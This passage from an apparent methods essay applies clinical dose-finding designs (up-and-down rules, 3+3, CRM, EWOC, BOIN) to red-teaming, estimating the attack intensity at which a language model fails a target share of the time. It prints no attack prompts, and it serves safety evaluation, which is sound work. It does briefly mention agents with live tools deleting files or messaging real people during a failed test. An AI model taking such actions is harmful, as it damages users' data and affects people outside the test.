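To aim lower, the team has to make upward steps rarer. The biased-coin rule still steps down after every failure, but after a safe run it steps up only with probability $\Gamma/(1-\Gamma)$, where $\Gamma$ is the target failure rate, and otherwise repeats the same dose. At a dose that fails with probability $\Gamma$, the chance of a step up is $(1-\Gamma)\times\Gamma/(1-\Gamma) = \Gamma$, which equals the chance of a step down. For a 30% target, the probability of stepping up after a safe run is $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$.

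Anaesthetists use the mirror image of this rule to find doses that work for 90% of patients. In *Determination of the 90% effective dose of propofol*, inadequate sedation led to a higher dose for the next patient. After adequate sedation, the next dose was lowered only if a random number from 1 to 9 was a 1, which gives the required probability of $0.1/0.9$, or 11%.

The k-in-a-row rule needs no random numbers. The dose goes up after $k$ consecutive safe runs at the same level and down after any failure. Its trials gather around the dose where $k$ safe runs in a row have an even chance:

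$$(1-p)^k = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad p = 1 - 2^{-1/k}$$

This gives a target of 29.3% for two in a row, 20.6% for three and 15.9% for four. The table shows the long-run share of trials at each level in the constructed example.

| Level | True failure probability | Original rule | Biased coin, 30% target | Two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.014 to 0.073 | 1.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 0.155 | 8.5% | 27.4% | 27.5% |
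| 5 | 0.30 | 24.0% | 33.1% | 35.5% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 33.5% | 19.8% | 20.5% |
| 7 | 0.70 | 24.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| 8 | 0.845 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Two in a row concentrates the trials slightly better than the coin, and Oron proves that k-in-a-row always does so when the two rules have the same target. In his calculations, the coin also typically needed 20% to 40% more trials to remove the effect of the starting dose. He recommends k-in-a-row unless no value of $k$ comes close to the target.

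A third method uses steps of unequal size. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* to test whether truck experts could feel small changes in acceleration, with 20 trials per condition. The difference in acceleration grew by two steps after a wrong answer and shrank by one after a right answer, which targets the difference at which two-thirds of answers are correct. For a red team, moving up one level after a safe run and down two after a failure would target a failure rate of one-third. A target of exactly 30% needs downward steps 2.33 times as large as upward ones, so that target suits a dose that the team can vary finely.

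*Staircase bioassay* (1991) reports that up-and-down designs can estimate the 50% dose with as few as one-fifth of the subjects that fixed designs need. The saving is much smaller in the constructed example. Once the rules have settled, the original rule provides 54% more information per trial than the even spread, and the two-in-a-row rule provides 33% more. The eight-level ladder already brackets the threshold fairly closely, so the even spread wastes fewer trials than it would on a ladder with many doses far from the threshold.

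### Ten trials on the constructed example

Suppose the team uses two in a row and starts at level 4. The results below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Trial | Level | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | safe | stay |
| 2 | 4 | failure | down |
| 3 | 3 | safe | stay |
| 4 | 3 | safe | up |
| 5 | 4 | safe | stay |
| 6 | 4 | safe | up |
| 7 | 5 | safe | stay |
| 8 | 5 | safe | up |
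| 9 | 6 | failure | down |
| 10 | 5 | safe | stay |

The early failure at level 4 had a probability of only 15.5%, but because of it the team had to run four extra trials, two at level 3 and two at level 4, before the dose could rise to level 5. After ten trials, the team had seen no failures in two trials at level 3, one in four at level 4, none in three at level 5, and one in the single trial at level 6.

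### Estimating the threshold afterwards

The dose at which a run ends is a poor estimate, because in the long run the two-in-a-row rule is at level 5 only about 36% of the time. Better estimates use the whole sequence in one of several ways.

Averaging the doses of all ten trials gives 4.3. Many researchers average only the reversals, which are the trials whose result differs from the one before. Here the reversals are trials 2, 3, 9 and 10, at levels 4, 3, 6 and 5, which average 4.5. Oron argues against this method because it discards data and because reversals occur disproportionately often at doses far from the centre. In the constructed example, under the original rule, a trial at level 8 is about 1.7 times as likely to be a reversal as one at level 6. He recommends dropping an initial stretch of trials, which the starting dose affects most, and averaging all the rest.

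Averages are also biased when the threshold is near one end of the ladder, because the doses can spread only in the other direction, which pulls the average away from that end. They can be biased even when the threshold is far from both ends. In the constructed example, the long-run average under the two-in-a-row rule is 4.8, slightly below the threshold.

The alternative is to estimate the failure curve from the results and find the dose where it crosses the target. Choosing doses adaptively doesn't prevent this, because each dose depends only on earlier results and perhaps a coin toss. The likelihood therefore has the same form as in an experiment with doses fixed in advance.

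Isotonic regression, which pools neighbouring rates that are out of order, does this without assuming a particular curve. In the ten trials, the rate is 25% at level 4 and zero at level 5, so pooling gives both levels a rate of one in seven, or 14%. A straight line from 14% at level 5 to 100% at level 6 crosses 30% at a dose of 5.2.

Pooling makes the estimated curve flat between levels 4 and 5, although the true curve probably rises there. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) replaces the flat stretch with a single point at the average level of the pooled trials. With four trials at level 4 and three at level 5, that point is at 4.43, and the line from there to level 6 crosses 30% at level 4.7. In the paper's simulations of the two-in-a-row rule with 20 trials, the two methods gave different answers in 28% of runs on logistic curves. In those runs, centring reduced the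 mean squared error by about 30%.

The same ten results gave estimates of 4.3, 4.5, 4.7 and 5.2 depending on the method, so the team should choose the method in advance. Centred isotonic regression is a reasonable default because the starting dose and the ends of the ladder affect it less than they affect an average. If the team trusts the logistic shape, it can fit that curve instead. Lilljebjörn and colleagues also fitted a curve rather than averaging reversals.

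None of these methods gives precise estimates from a small sample. Oron and Flournoy tested confidence intervals for the 30% dose on thousands of randomly drawn curves with five levels. With 20 trials on smooth curves, intervals meant to contain the true dose 90% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time, even though they were about two levels wide. Coverage rose to 88% with 40 trials. On staircase-shaped curves, coverage stayed between 75% and 77% even with 80 trials, so these intervals are unreliable if the model's behaviour changes in jumps.

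A hospital experiment that Oron helped to design shows what can go wrong. Propofol, an anaesthetic, often hurts when injected, and the doctors wanted to find the share of propofol in a two-drug mixture that would cause pain in 20% of patients. They began with the four-in-a-row rule. Pain was so rare in the first 58 patients that the results conflicted with earlier studies. Only one of five patients given pure propofol reported pain, compared with about 70% in the literature. A second observer then took over the scoring, the rule changed to three in a row, and pain became more common. The first group also included a few patients who were too old for the study, and their results influenced the doses of everyone after them.

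From the last 32 patients only, the team estimated the 20% dose at 67.5% propofol, with a 95% interval from 55.9% to 79.1%. The steps were 10 percentage points, so the interval was more than two steps wide, with about as many trials as the red team has in the constructed example.

### Starting dose and step size

Cancer trials start at low doses to protect patients. A red team in a closed test environment usually has less reason to start low, and doing so uses many trials. Under the two-in-a-row rule, a run that starts at level 1 of the constructed example takes an average of 10.5 trials, about a third of the budget, before its first trial at level 5. A run that starts at level 8 takes an average of 5.2, because a single failure is enough to step down.

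Oron recommends starting where the rule would need about the same number of trials to reach either end of the plausible range. For two in a row, that is two-thirds of the way up, which means level 6 on the eight-level ladder. Reaching the top from there takes at least four trials, and reaching the bottom takes at least five. Level 6 happens to be next to the threshold in the example, so the rule would do better than usual. If high doses cost much more, as with very long contexts, a somewhat lower start may be worthwhile.

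The first failure is not a reliable sign that the search has reached its target. In a run that starts at level 1, it comes below level 5 in 44% of cases, because the rule has to pass through every low level, and each has a small chance of producing a failure.

Small steps keep the trials close to the threshold once the search has reached it, but the search needs more trials to get there. Oron suggests spacing the levels so that the failure probability rises by about 10 to 15 percentage points per level near the target, roughly half the traditional spacing. The constructed ladder is close to this, with a rise of 14.5 points from level 4 to level 5 and 20 points from level 5 to level 6. A team that doesn't know the curve has to guess the spacing. It could start with large steps and halve them later, but a reliable signal for the change, such as the third reversal, often takes a dozen or more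 trials to appear. With a budget of 30, that leaves too few trials for the smaller steps to help much.

### The 3+3 rule

Cancer researchers developed a different rule, called 3+3, for the first trials of a drug in people. In red-team terms, it starts with three trials at the lowest level. If none fails, the next three are one level higher. If two or three fail, the search stops. If exactly one fails, the tester runs three more at the same level, then moves up if none of those fails and stops otherwise. In the simplest version, the result is the level below the one where the search stopped.

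At a level with failure probability $p$, the chance of moving up is

$$g(p) = (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \times (1-p)^3$$

The first term is the probability of no failures in three trials. The second is the probability of one failure followed by three safe runs. To name level 5, the rule has to move up from each of the first five levels and then stop at level 6. The probability is

$$0.998 \times 0.988 \times 0.947 \times 0.804 \times 0.494 \times (1-0.172) = 0.31$$

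The same calculation for the other levels gives the rule's exact performance on the constructed example. The last column shows a stricter version that names a level only if six trials there produce at most one failure, and otherwise moves further down.

| Level | Chance of moving up | Named, simple version | Named, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3, or none | at least 99% | 7% | 7% |
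| 3 | 95% | 18% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 38% | 41% |
| 5 | 49% | 31% | 28% |
| 6 or above | 17% or less | 6% | 4% |

The simple version picks the correct level 31% of the time and a lower one 63% of the time, using 18.6 trials on average. This is slightly better than the even spread with the crude rule, which was correct 28% of the time with 30 trials. But the simple version's errors are much more lopsided, so a team that uses it will usually report that the model is less robust than it is.

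The rule errs low partly because it can stop at any level and never resumes. A run of bad luck at level 3 or 4 ends the search, whereas an up-and-down rule would climb back. The rule also errs low because its estimate is the level below the one where it stops. Even when the search reaches level 5, it has only a 49% chance of moving up, and if it doesn't, the estimate is level 4. Using the stopping level as the estimate instead would be correct 38% of the time, too low 25% of the time and too high 37% of the time.

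The team also cannot aim the 3+3 rule at a chosen failure rate. The rule's instructions don't include a target, so a team looking for the 10% threshold would get the same answer as a team looking for the 30% threshold. The failure rate at the named level also depends on the spacing of the ladder. In the constructed example, adding a level halfway between each pair of adjacent levels reduces the chance of naming level 5 or higher from 37% to 21%, even though the model and its failure curve are unchanged, because the rule has more opportunities to stop early.

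The ladder can also make the rule look better. Norris (2025), in *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols That Extend Naturally to Admit Titration*, calculated that the stricter version would recommend the middle dose 56% of the time if three doses had toxicity rates of about 5%, 20% and 50%. With so few low doses, the rule was less likely to stop too soon.

Norris also found a contradiction in the rule that critics had missed for decades. Suppose six patients receive each of two doses. If one patient at each dose has a toxic reaction, the rule recommends the higher dose. If both reactions occur at the higher dose, it recommends the lower one. Yet the first set of results is more worrying, because it has the same number of reactions and one of them came at a lower dose. The contradiction arises because the rule uses only the results at a given dose to determine whether that dose is acceptable. Designs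 that fit a curve to all the results avoid this restriction and generally do better in simulations.

### When a simple rule is still the right choice

*A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* criticises the biased coin for ignoring all but the latest outcomes. This is a fair criticism of how the design chooses doses, but the final estimate can still use every trial. Choosing doses this way may be acceptable if the team has no trustworthy model of the failure curve, or if several testers must follow the same procedure without software. An outsider can also check from the log that every dose followed the rule.

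Oron recommends roughly 24 to 48 trials for the two-in-a-row rule and 16 to 32 for the original rule, and advises against fewer than ten for any version. The trial report *Optimal programmed intermittent epidural bolus volume for dural puncture epidural labor analgesia* cites simulations in which 20 to 40 participants were enough for a stable estimate with the biased coin. A budget of 30 is within these ranges, but the wide intervals in Oron and Flournoy's simulations suggest that this many trials would locate the threshold only to within a level or so.

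These rules work poorly for low target failure rates because they climb slowly. Moving up only after six safe runs in a row targets a 10.9% failure rate, so each upward step takes at least six trials, and a budget of 30 allows at most five upward steps. The biased-coin rule is also slow, because with a 10% target it moves up after only one in nine safe runs on average.

If speed matters more than the number of trials, the team can run two trials at once, moving up if both are safe and down otherwise. This has the same 29.3% target as requiring two safe trials in a row, but it uses more trials because the second one runs even when the first fails.

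A team can also combine a simple rule with a model. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2012) simulated such combinations for cancer trials. On average, the combinations did somewhat better than up-and-down or model-based designs alone, especially after 32 patients, and their performance varied less across scenarios.

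## Dose-finding designs from cancer trials

When researchers first give a new cancer drug to people, they usually look for the maximum tolerated dose, the dose at which a chosen share of patients have a severe side effect. This dose is a failure threshold, with each patient as a trial, a severe side effect as a failure, and the chosen share as the target rate. Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, puts the usual size of such a study at 30 to 50 patients, which is close to a red team's query budget. Since 1990, statisticians have developed designs for these studies that aim at a stated target rate and, unlike the 3+3 rule, can return to a dose after moving away from it.

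### The continual reassessment method

John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher published the continual reassessment method (CRM) in 1990. After each result or small group of results, the team fits a failure curve to all the data so far, then runs the next trial at the dose whose estimated failure rate is closest to the target.

Before the first trial, the team guesses the failure rate at every dose. This list of guesses is the skeleton. A simple model with one unknown number, $a$, then raises or lowers the whole list:

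$$p_i = s_i^{\exp(a)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the skeleton value (the guessed failure rate) at dose $i$, and $p_i$ is the modelled failure rate. If $a$ is zero, the modelled rates equal the skeleton values. A negative $a$ makes every rate higher than its skeleton value, and a positive $a$ makes every rate lower. The rates rise with dose for any value of $a$.

Suppose the skeleton is 0.19 at level 4 and 0.30 at level 5, and $a$ can be −0.7, 0 or 0.7, with prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The team runs three trials at level 5 and sees two failures. For each value of $a$, the chance of that result is $3p^2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the modelled failure rate at level 5. To get the updated probabilities, the team multiplies each chance by the prior probability of that value of $a$, then scales the products to add up to one.

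| $a$ | Rate at level 4 | Rate at level 5 | Prior probability | Chance of two failures in three | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.438 | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.408 | 0.506 |
| 0 | 0.190 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.189 | 0.468 |
| 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.089 | 0.250 | 0.021 | 0.027 |

The new estimate for each level is the average of its three modelled rates, weighted by the updated probabilities. This gives 0.42 at level 5 and 0.31 at level 4. Level 4 is now closest to the 30% target, so the team moves down to it for the next trial, although it has not yet run any trials at that level.

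If the next three trials at level 4 are all safe, the estimates fall to 0.24 at level 4 and 0.35 at level 5, and the search returns to level 5. The 3+3 rule would have stopped permanently after the two failures.

A three-value prior simplifies the arithmetic, but real designs use a continuous one. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models*, gave the corresponding parameter of a logistic model a normal prior with variance 1.34. In the power model above, values within one standard deviation of that prior's mean give failure rates from 2% to 68% at level 5, a range so wide that a few results can outweigh the skeleton.

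*How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes how to build the skeleton without guessing the failure rate at each of the eight levels separately. The method uses the target rate, a first guess at the threshold, and a range of failure rates acceptable at the chosen level. For a 30% target, a first guess of level 5 and a range of 24% to 36%, the power model gives 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.19, 0.30, 0.42, 0.54 and 0.64. The spacing matters more than the exact values. If neighbouring values are too close together, the search climbs slowly, and if they are too far apart, it may not settle on the threshold.

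One parameter is too few to match a whole failure curve. In the constructed example, a model with the right failure rate at level 5 gives an estimate of 0.64 at level 8, where the true rate is 0.845. Wheeler and colleagues explain that a one-parameter model can still find the threshold reliably, because most trials end up near the threshold and the model only has to be right there. A second parameter would describe the whole curve better but usually slows the search. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, acknowledge that concentrating patients at a few doses makes the full curve hard to estimate, but say that a dose-finding study rarely needs it. A red team that also wants to report failure rates far from the threshold would need a different design.

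### Escalation with overdose control

The CRM treats a dose slightly above the threshold and a dose slightly below it as equally good choices, but many doctors prefer the lower dose because it harms fewer patients. Under escalation with overdose control (EWOC), the team therefore chooses the highest dose whose estimated probability of being above the threshold is at most a chosen limit $\alpha$, such as 25%.

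After the six trials above, there is still a 24.7% probability that $a$ is −0.7, in which case level 3 and every level above it fail more than 30% of the time. A 25% limit just allows level 5, the same choice as the CRM. A 5% limit, which Lee used, lowers the next trial to level 2. With a continuous prior, the choice would change more gradually as the limit changed.

The limit also has a meaning in terms of costs. Lee notes that, for a dose $d$ and a true threshold $d^*$, EWOC minimises the expected value of this loss:

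$$L(d,d^*) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(d^*-d) & \text{if } d \le d^* \\ (1-\alpha)\,(d-d^*) & \text{if } d > d^* \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ at 25%, the penalty for a dose one level too high is three times the penalty for a dose one level too low. With $\alpha$ at 5%, it is 19 times as large. If the two penalties are equal, $\alpha$ is 50% and the rule chooses the median estimate of the threshold.

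### Interval designs

The CRM and EWOC need software during the study, and many doctors distrust a recommendation they cannot check by hand. James and colleagues cite reviews that found model-based designs in only 1.6% of phase I trials from 1991 to 2006 and 3.3% of those from 2007 to 2008. In the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which Suyu Liu and Ying Yuan published in 2015, the team calculates two boundaries before the study and then only has to compare the observed failure rate at the current dose with them.

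The boundaries come from three possible failure rates: the target $p^*$, a rate $p_1$ that is clearly too low, and a rate $p_2$ that is clearly too high. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, give the recommended values as $p_1 = 0.6p^*$ and $p_2 = 1.4p^*$. If all three are equally likely beforehand, these boundaries minimise the chance of a wrong move:

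$$\lambda_{\text{up}} = \frac{\ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p^*}}{\ln\dfrac{p^*(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p^*)}}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{down}} = \frac{\ln\dfrac{1-p^*}{1-p_2}}{\ln\dfrac{p_2(1-p^*)}{p^*(1-p_2)}}$$

For a 30% target, $p_1$ is 0.18 and $p_2$ is 0.42, so

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} = \frac{\ln(0.82/0.70)}{\ln(0.246/0.126)} = \frac{0.1582}{0.6691} = 0.236, \qquad \lambda_{\text{down}} = \frac{\ln(0.70/0.58)}{\ln(0.294/0.174)} = \frac{0.1881}{0.5245} = 0.3585$$

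The search moves up one level if the observed rate is 0.236 or less, moves down if it is above 0.358 (the usual shortened form of the second boundary), and otherwise stays. Each boundary is the observed rate at which two of the three candidate rates fit the data equally well. Below 0.236, a true rate of 18% fits better than 30%, and above 0.358, 42% fits better than 30%. The number of trials cancels out of this comparison, so the boundaries are the same however many trials have been run.

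| Trials so far at the current level | Move up if failures are at most | Move down if failures are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 |

The counts include every trial at that level, even those from an earlier visit. In the example above, BOIN also moves down after two failures in three trials at level 5, and back up after three safe trials at level 4. If the next three trials at level 5 are safe, the level has two failures in six trials, or 33%, and the search stays at level 5. The up-and-down rules would choose the next dose without using the results from the first visit.

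BOIN still makes many wrong moves in small samples. If the first three trials are at level 5, the correct level, the search stays there 44% of the time, moves up 34% of the time and down 22% of the time. After the last trial, the team smooths the observed rates with isotonic regression and selects the level whose smoothed rate is closest to the target.

The design usually includes a safety rule as well. If at least three patients have received a dose and the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds the target is above 95%, investigators stop using that dose and all higher ones. For a 30% target, toxicity in three of three patients or four of six is enough to trigger the rule.

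The keyboard design makes similar decisions with a different method. Barnett, George and colleagues (2024) explain in *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* that it divides the range from 0 to 100% into intervals of equal width, called keys, one of which surrounds the target. After each group of results, the team finds the key most likely to contain the failure rate at the current dose. The team moves to a higher dose if that key is below the target key, moves to a lower dose if it is above, and stays if it is the target key. With a target key of 25% to 35% and a uniform prior, one failure in three trials gives the target key a probability of 17.5% and the next key up 17.2%, so the team stays at the current dose. The modified toxicity probability interval design, mTPI, is similar but compares three intervals of unequal width, dividing the probability of each by its width.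 Its successor, mTPI-2, is equivalent to the keyboard design.

### Graded outcomes

These designs all reduce an outcome to yes or no. A judge that scores responses on a scale from refusal to full compliance provides more detail, and some cancer designs can use it. The generalised version of BOIN, gBOIN, compares the mean score at the current dose with two boundaries. *An adaptive gBOIN design with shrinkage boundaries for phase I dose-finding trials* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows that scores between 0 and 1 can use the same boundary formulas as yes-or-no outcomes. For normally distributed scores, the boundaries are the midpoints between the target and each of the two alternative values. With a target of 0.30 and the usual alternatives, the boundaries are 0.24 and 0.36.

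Suppose a judge gives 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for partial compliance and 1 for full compliance, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The mean is 0.30 and the variance is 0.135. A yes-or-no outcome with the same mean has a variance of 0.21, so the graded score needs 36% fewer trials to estimate its mean with the same precision.

But the mean score measures something different from the failure rate. A mean of 0.30 could come from full compliance in 30% of trials or from partial compliance, scored 0.5, in 60%. A team should use graded scores to set the threshold only if it considers two partial failures as bad as one full failure.

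Fixed boundaries also have a drawback in long searches. If two levels have mean scores between the boundaries, gBOIN can keep moving between them or settle on the wrong one. Mu and colleagues move the boundaries closer to the target as results accumulate, and prove that the search then converges on a level that exactly meets the target, if one exists. This guarantee is of little practical help with 30 trials.

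Lee's design models a continuous toxicity score as the sum of 200 small regression trees, each a step function of dose, instead of choosing a curve. The sum is constrained never to fall as the dose rises. A patient counts as having a severe reaction if the score reaches a set limit, and the target is the dose at which 10% of patients have one. Lee simulated 100 studies of 45 patients on each of seven curves and compared two versions of the tree model with three models of fixed shape.

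On a curve made of two straight pieces, the tree models missed the true dose by 3% on average and the fixed-shape models by 10%. On a straight line, the simplest fixed-shape model had exactly the right form and missed by 1.2%, while the trees missed by 3% to 4%. The trees therefore protect against choosing the wrong curve, but they are less precise than a fixed-shape model with the right one. The scores in these simulations were much less noisy than a judge's are likely to be. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and later 0.2, on a scale where the limit for a severe reaction was 3. A five-point compliance score would vary far more and would not follow the normal distribution that the model assumes.

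### How often the designs find the right dose

A design's operating characteristics are how often it picks the right dose, how far its choices are from that dose and how many trials it uses. Cancer researchers also count how many patients receive doses above the threshold. These figures depend on the true failure curve, so researchers choose several plausible curves and simulate hundreds or thousands of studies under each.

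*A Benchmark for Dose Finding Studies with Continuous Outcomes* (2017) describes a calculation that O'Quigley and others proposed in 2002 to find the limit on how well any design can do on a given curve. It assumes that each trial shows whether the model would have failed at every dose on the ladder, not just the one tested. With 30 such complete records on the constructed example, choosing the level whose observed failure rate is closest to 30% would be correct about 75% of the time. A real trial shows the outcome at only one dose, so a real design should do worse unless its prior guess happens to favour the right level. On the same curve, the 3+3 rule was correct 31% of the time and the even spread 28%.

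Spino, Jahnke and colleagues (2016) compared the CRM with the 3+3 rule in *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, using four doses and a 30% target. They simulated 10,000 studies for each of four curves. The CRM used about 12 patients on average, and the 3+3 rule used 10 to 14.

| True failure rates at the four doses | 3+3 correct | CRM correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 30%, 40%, 60% | 35% | 62% |
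| 5%, 5%, 30%, 30% | 46% | 72% |
| 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% | 31% | 42% |
| 0%, 25%, 30%, 45% | 25% | 34% |

The CRM did better than the 3+3 rule on all four curves with a similar number of patients. Its low score on the last curve overstates its error, because in 48% of studies it chose the dose with a 25% failure rate, close to the target. In 40% of studies on that curve, the 3+3 rule chose the dose that never caused a failure.

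The advantage is less consistent in the simulations by James and colleagues. They tested six skeletons on eight curves with five doses and at most 30 patients, simulating 1,000 studies per curve. The correct answer was the highest dose with a toxicity rate of 33% or less. Averaged over the curves, the CRM was correct in 54% to 64% of studies, depending on the skeleton, and the 3+3 rule in 50%. But four of the six skeletons did worse than the 3+3 rule on a curve from a study of the drug AZD3514, and five did worse on an artificial S-shaped curve. On the AZD3514 curve, the 3+3 rule was correct in 65% of studies and the worst skeleton in 35%. The correct dose on that curve had a toxicity rate of 17% and the next dose 50%, so the 33% target was about midway between them, and a small error in the fitted curve was enough to change the answer.

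The skeleton that matched the truth was not always the best. On the S-shaped curve, it gave the correct answer 33% of the time, compared with 50% for a skeleton with a different shape. A team therefore has to simulate the whole design on several curves, including some that contradict its guess, rather than just choose the skeleton that seems most realistic.

The CRM has no advantage over the other methods if the curve jumps from no failures to certain failure between two neighbouring doses. James and colleagues included one such curve, and every method found the right dose every time.

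The simpler interval designs perform about as well as the CRM. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* compared seven designs on 15 curves. The 3+3 rule generally did worst, while BOIN, the keyboard design and mTPI had similar accuracy. The CRM did better than the others for a 20% target and on some curves for higher targets. One model-based design with a strict overdose rule also had low accuracy, especially when the lowest dose was correct, because the rule tended to end the study early.

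The spacing of failure rates along the ladder can matter more than the choice among these designs. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, simulated eleven designs and found all of them much more accurate when the failure rates just above and below the correct dose were far from the rate at that dose. Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando (2025), in *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*, simulated 1,000 studies of BOIN on each of eight curves, with six doses, 36 patients and a 30% target. BOIN chose the correct dose 34% of the time when the neighbouring doses had failure rates of 20% and 35%, and 62% of the time when the rates were 9% and 45%.

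The constructed example, with rates of 15.5% and 50% on either side of the threshold, is more like the second curve. It also has more levels and fewer trials, so 62% would probably be optimistic.

Wakayama and colleagues also tested a version of BOIN that keeps its rules for choosing doses but replaces the isotonic regression at the end with a logistic curve that has weak priors on its two parameters. Average accuracy rose from 50% to 56%. The gain was largest, from 62% to 73%, on a curve that was not logistic. On another curve, whose rates did not come from any of the fitted models, accuracy fell by two points. A red team using this approach needs no software during the run, because it fits the curve only once, after the last trial.

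### What carries over to red teaming

As of December 2026, no published red-team study appears to use the CRM, EWOC or BOIN to choose its doses. Adaptive methods such as *CART*, by Zhang and colleagues, are designed to find as many failures as possible rather than to locate a threshold. The case for using the cancer designs therefore rests on the similarity of the two tasks and on simulations of patients, not on experience with language models.

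Finding an AI failure threshold is statistically very similar to finding a dose in a cancer trial, but a failed run in a closed test environment usually harms no one. Much of what cancer researchers add to these designs is meant to prevent harm, and a red team that keeps these safeguards loses information.

Of the precautions, starting at the lowest dose uses up the most trials. In the original CRM, researchers gave the first patient the dose they thought most likely to be correct. Many later studies start lower and forbid skipping an untested dose on the way up. On the constructed ladder, a search in groups of three that starts at level 1 needs at least 12 of its 30 trials to get past the first four levels. Those 12 provide about as much information as three or four trials at level 5. Even if the remaining 18 were all at level 5, the smallest possible standard error with a known slope would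 be 0.56 levels, compared with 0.47 if all 30 were at level 5.

BOIN would usually need more than 12 trials, because it moves up after three trials only if none fails, and the chance of passing all four levels without a failure is 42%.

Most of this waste comes from the groups of three. With one trial per level, reaching level 5 would take four trials and waste about three. Wheeler and colleagues also report that groups of one give better results than larger groups. Cancer studies often use larger groups because a patient's outcome can take weeks to appear, and treating several patients at once shortens the study. A red team with a fast judge can update after every run.

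Small upward steps can make the true threshold impossible to reach. Lee's simulated studies started at a dose of 6, used groups of three, limited each increase to 3.5 and never lowered the dose. The true threshold was 50. With 45 patients, the dose could reach 55, but with 30 it could reach only 37.5, so the final estimate had to be at least 25% too low. Both tree models ended at 37.5 in every 30-patient study. A red team can check for this in advance by counting the steps from the starting dose to the top of the ladder.

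The rule that permanently abandons a dose after several failures is also hard to justify when failures are harmless. If level 5 is the correct level and the team runs six trials there in two groups of three, it has about an 8% chance of permanently abandoning that level. Without the rule, BOIN would still move down after those failures, but it could return to level 5 later.

Failures do cause harm in some red-team tests. An agent with live tools might delete files or message real people. Simulated tools would remove most of that risk and allow a bolder search, but if the test needs the live system, the team has good reason to start at a low dose and raise it gradually. The same caution makes sense if failures produce hazardous material that someone has to read, store and protect, particularly if it becomes more dangerous at higher doses.

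Account limits are a third case, because a provider may suspend an account after repeated violations. The experiment may then be limited by the number of failures rather than the number of trials, which favours lower doses. If the slope $\beta$ is known, each trial gives information $\beta^2p(1-p)$ and produces $p$ failures on average, so the information per failure is $\beta^2(1-p)$. In the constructed example, this is 0.61 at level 4, 0.50 at level 5 and 0.36 at level 6. Testing at level 4 therefore gives 69% more information per failure than testing at level 6, but each failure takes about six trials instead of two.

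In all three cases, EWOC lets the team set its caution by how bad it considers an overshoot relative to an undershoot. A limit of 5%, as in Lee's simulations, would suit only a team that considers an overshoot 19 times as bad.

A team may still worry about overstating a model's robustness. In simulations by James and colleagues, the CRM selected a dose above the correct one in 14% to 31% of studies, depending on the skeleton, compared with only 5% for the 3+3 rule. Choosing cautious doses is a poor remedy because it yields less information near the threshold. The team can instead choose the most useful doses during the search, then report both its estimate and a lower confidence limit.

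Late outcomes are a problem in both fields. Some side effects appear only after months, and a human judge may need days to score a long transcript. *BE-BOIN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pauses the search until at least 51% of the outcomes at the current dose are known, unless the known failures already call for a lower dose. A red team could adopt that rule unchanged. It should not adopt the method's other feature, which counts a patient who has gone a long time without a side effect as probably safe, because a transcript does not become more likely to be safe the longer it waits for a judge.

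Chen and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that a study should have six times as many patients as dose levels. By that rule, the eight-level ladder would need 48 trials. A team with only 30 trials should consider dropping to five levels, as long as earlier evidence shows which part of the ladder matters and the remaining levels are close enough together to give a useful answer.

A red team can often base its skeleton and starting dose on results from the previous version of the same model, an advantage over cancer researchers, who have to rely largely on animal studies and similar drugs. The prior on $a$ should still be wide, because new safeguards can move the threshold by several levels. The team also needs separate evidence that failures rise with dose, because the CRM's model cannot represent a curve that falls.

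A team without a statistician might ask a language model which design to use. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, descriptions of 617 cancer studies and asking for a suitable type of design. The models' average accuracy across design types was 23% when they received only a basic description, 53% when they also received the detailed study plan and facts an expert would infer from it, and 73% when they also had to work through an expert's decision tree. The last figure is inflated because the reference answers came from the same tree.

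The most common mistake was misjudging whether side effects would appear too slowly to keep up with enrolment. This mistake matters little in a red-team test with quick scoring. Even so, the results suggest that a team should give the model the target rate, the ladder, the budget, the consequences of a failure and the scoring time, then check the recommended design by simulation.

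## Choosing the most informative next query

The continual reassessment method runs each trial at the dose that currently looks closest to the threshold. Bayesian optimal design instead runs it at the dose whose result should reduce the team's uncertainty the most. Researchers who study the senses have developed this idea in detail, because their experiments also collect yes-or-no responses at intensities the experimenter chooses.

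### Entropy and expected information gain

A method of this kind combines a model of the curve, a prior and a utility function (Bak and Pillow, 2018, *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*). The prior gives a probability to each possible curve before the first trial. The utility function measures how much a result would improve the team's knowledge.

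The most common utility function uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If the unknown quantity $\theta$ has possible values $\theta_i$, its entropy in bits is

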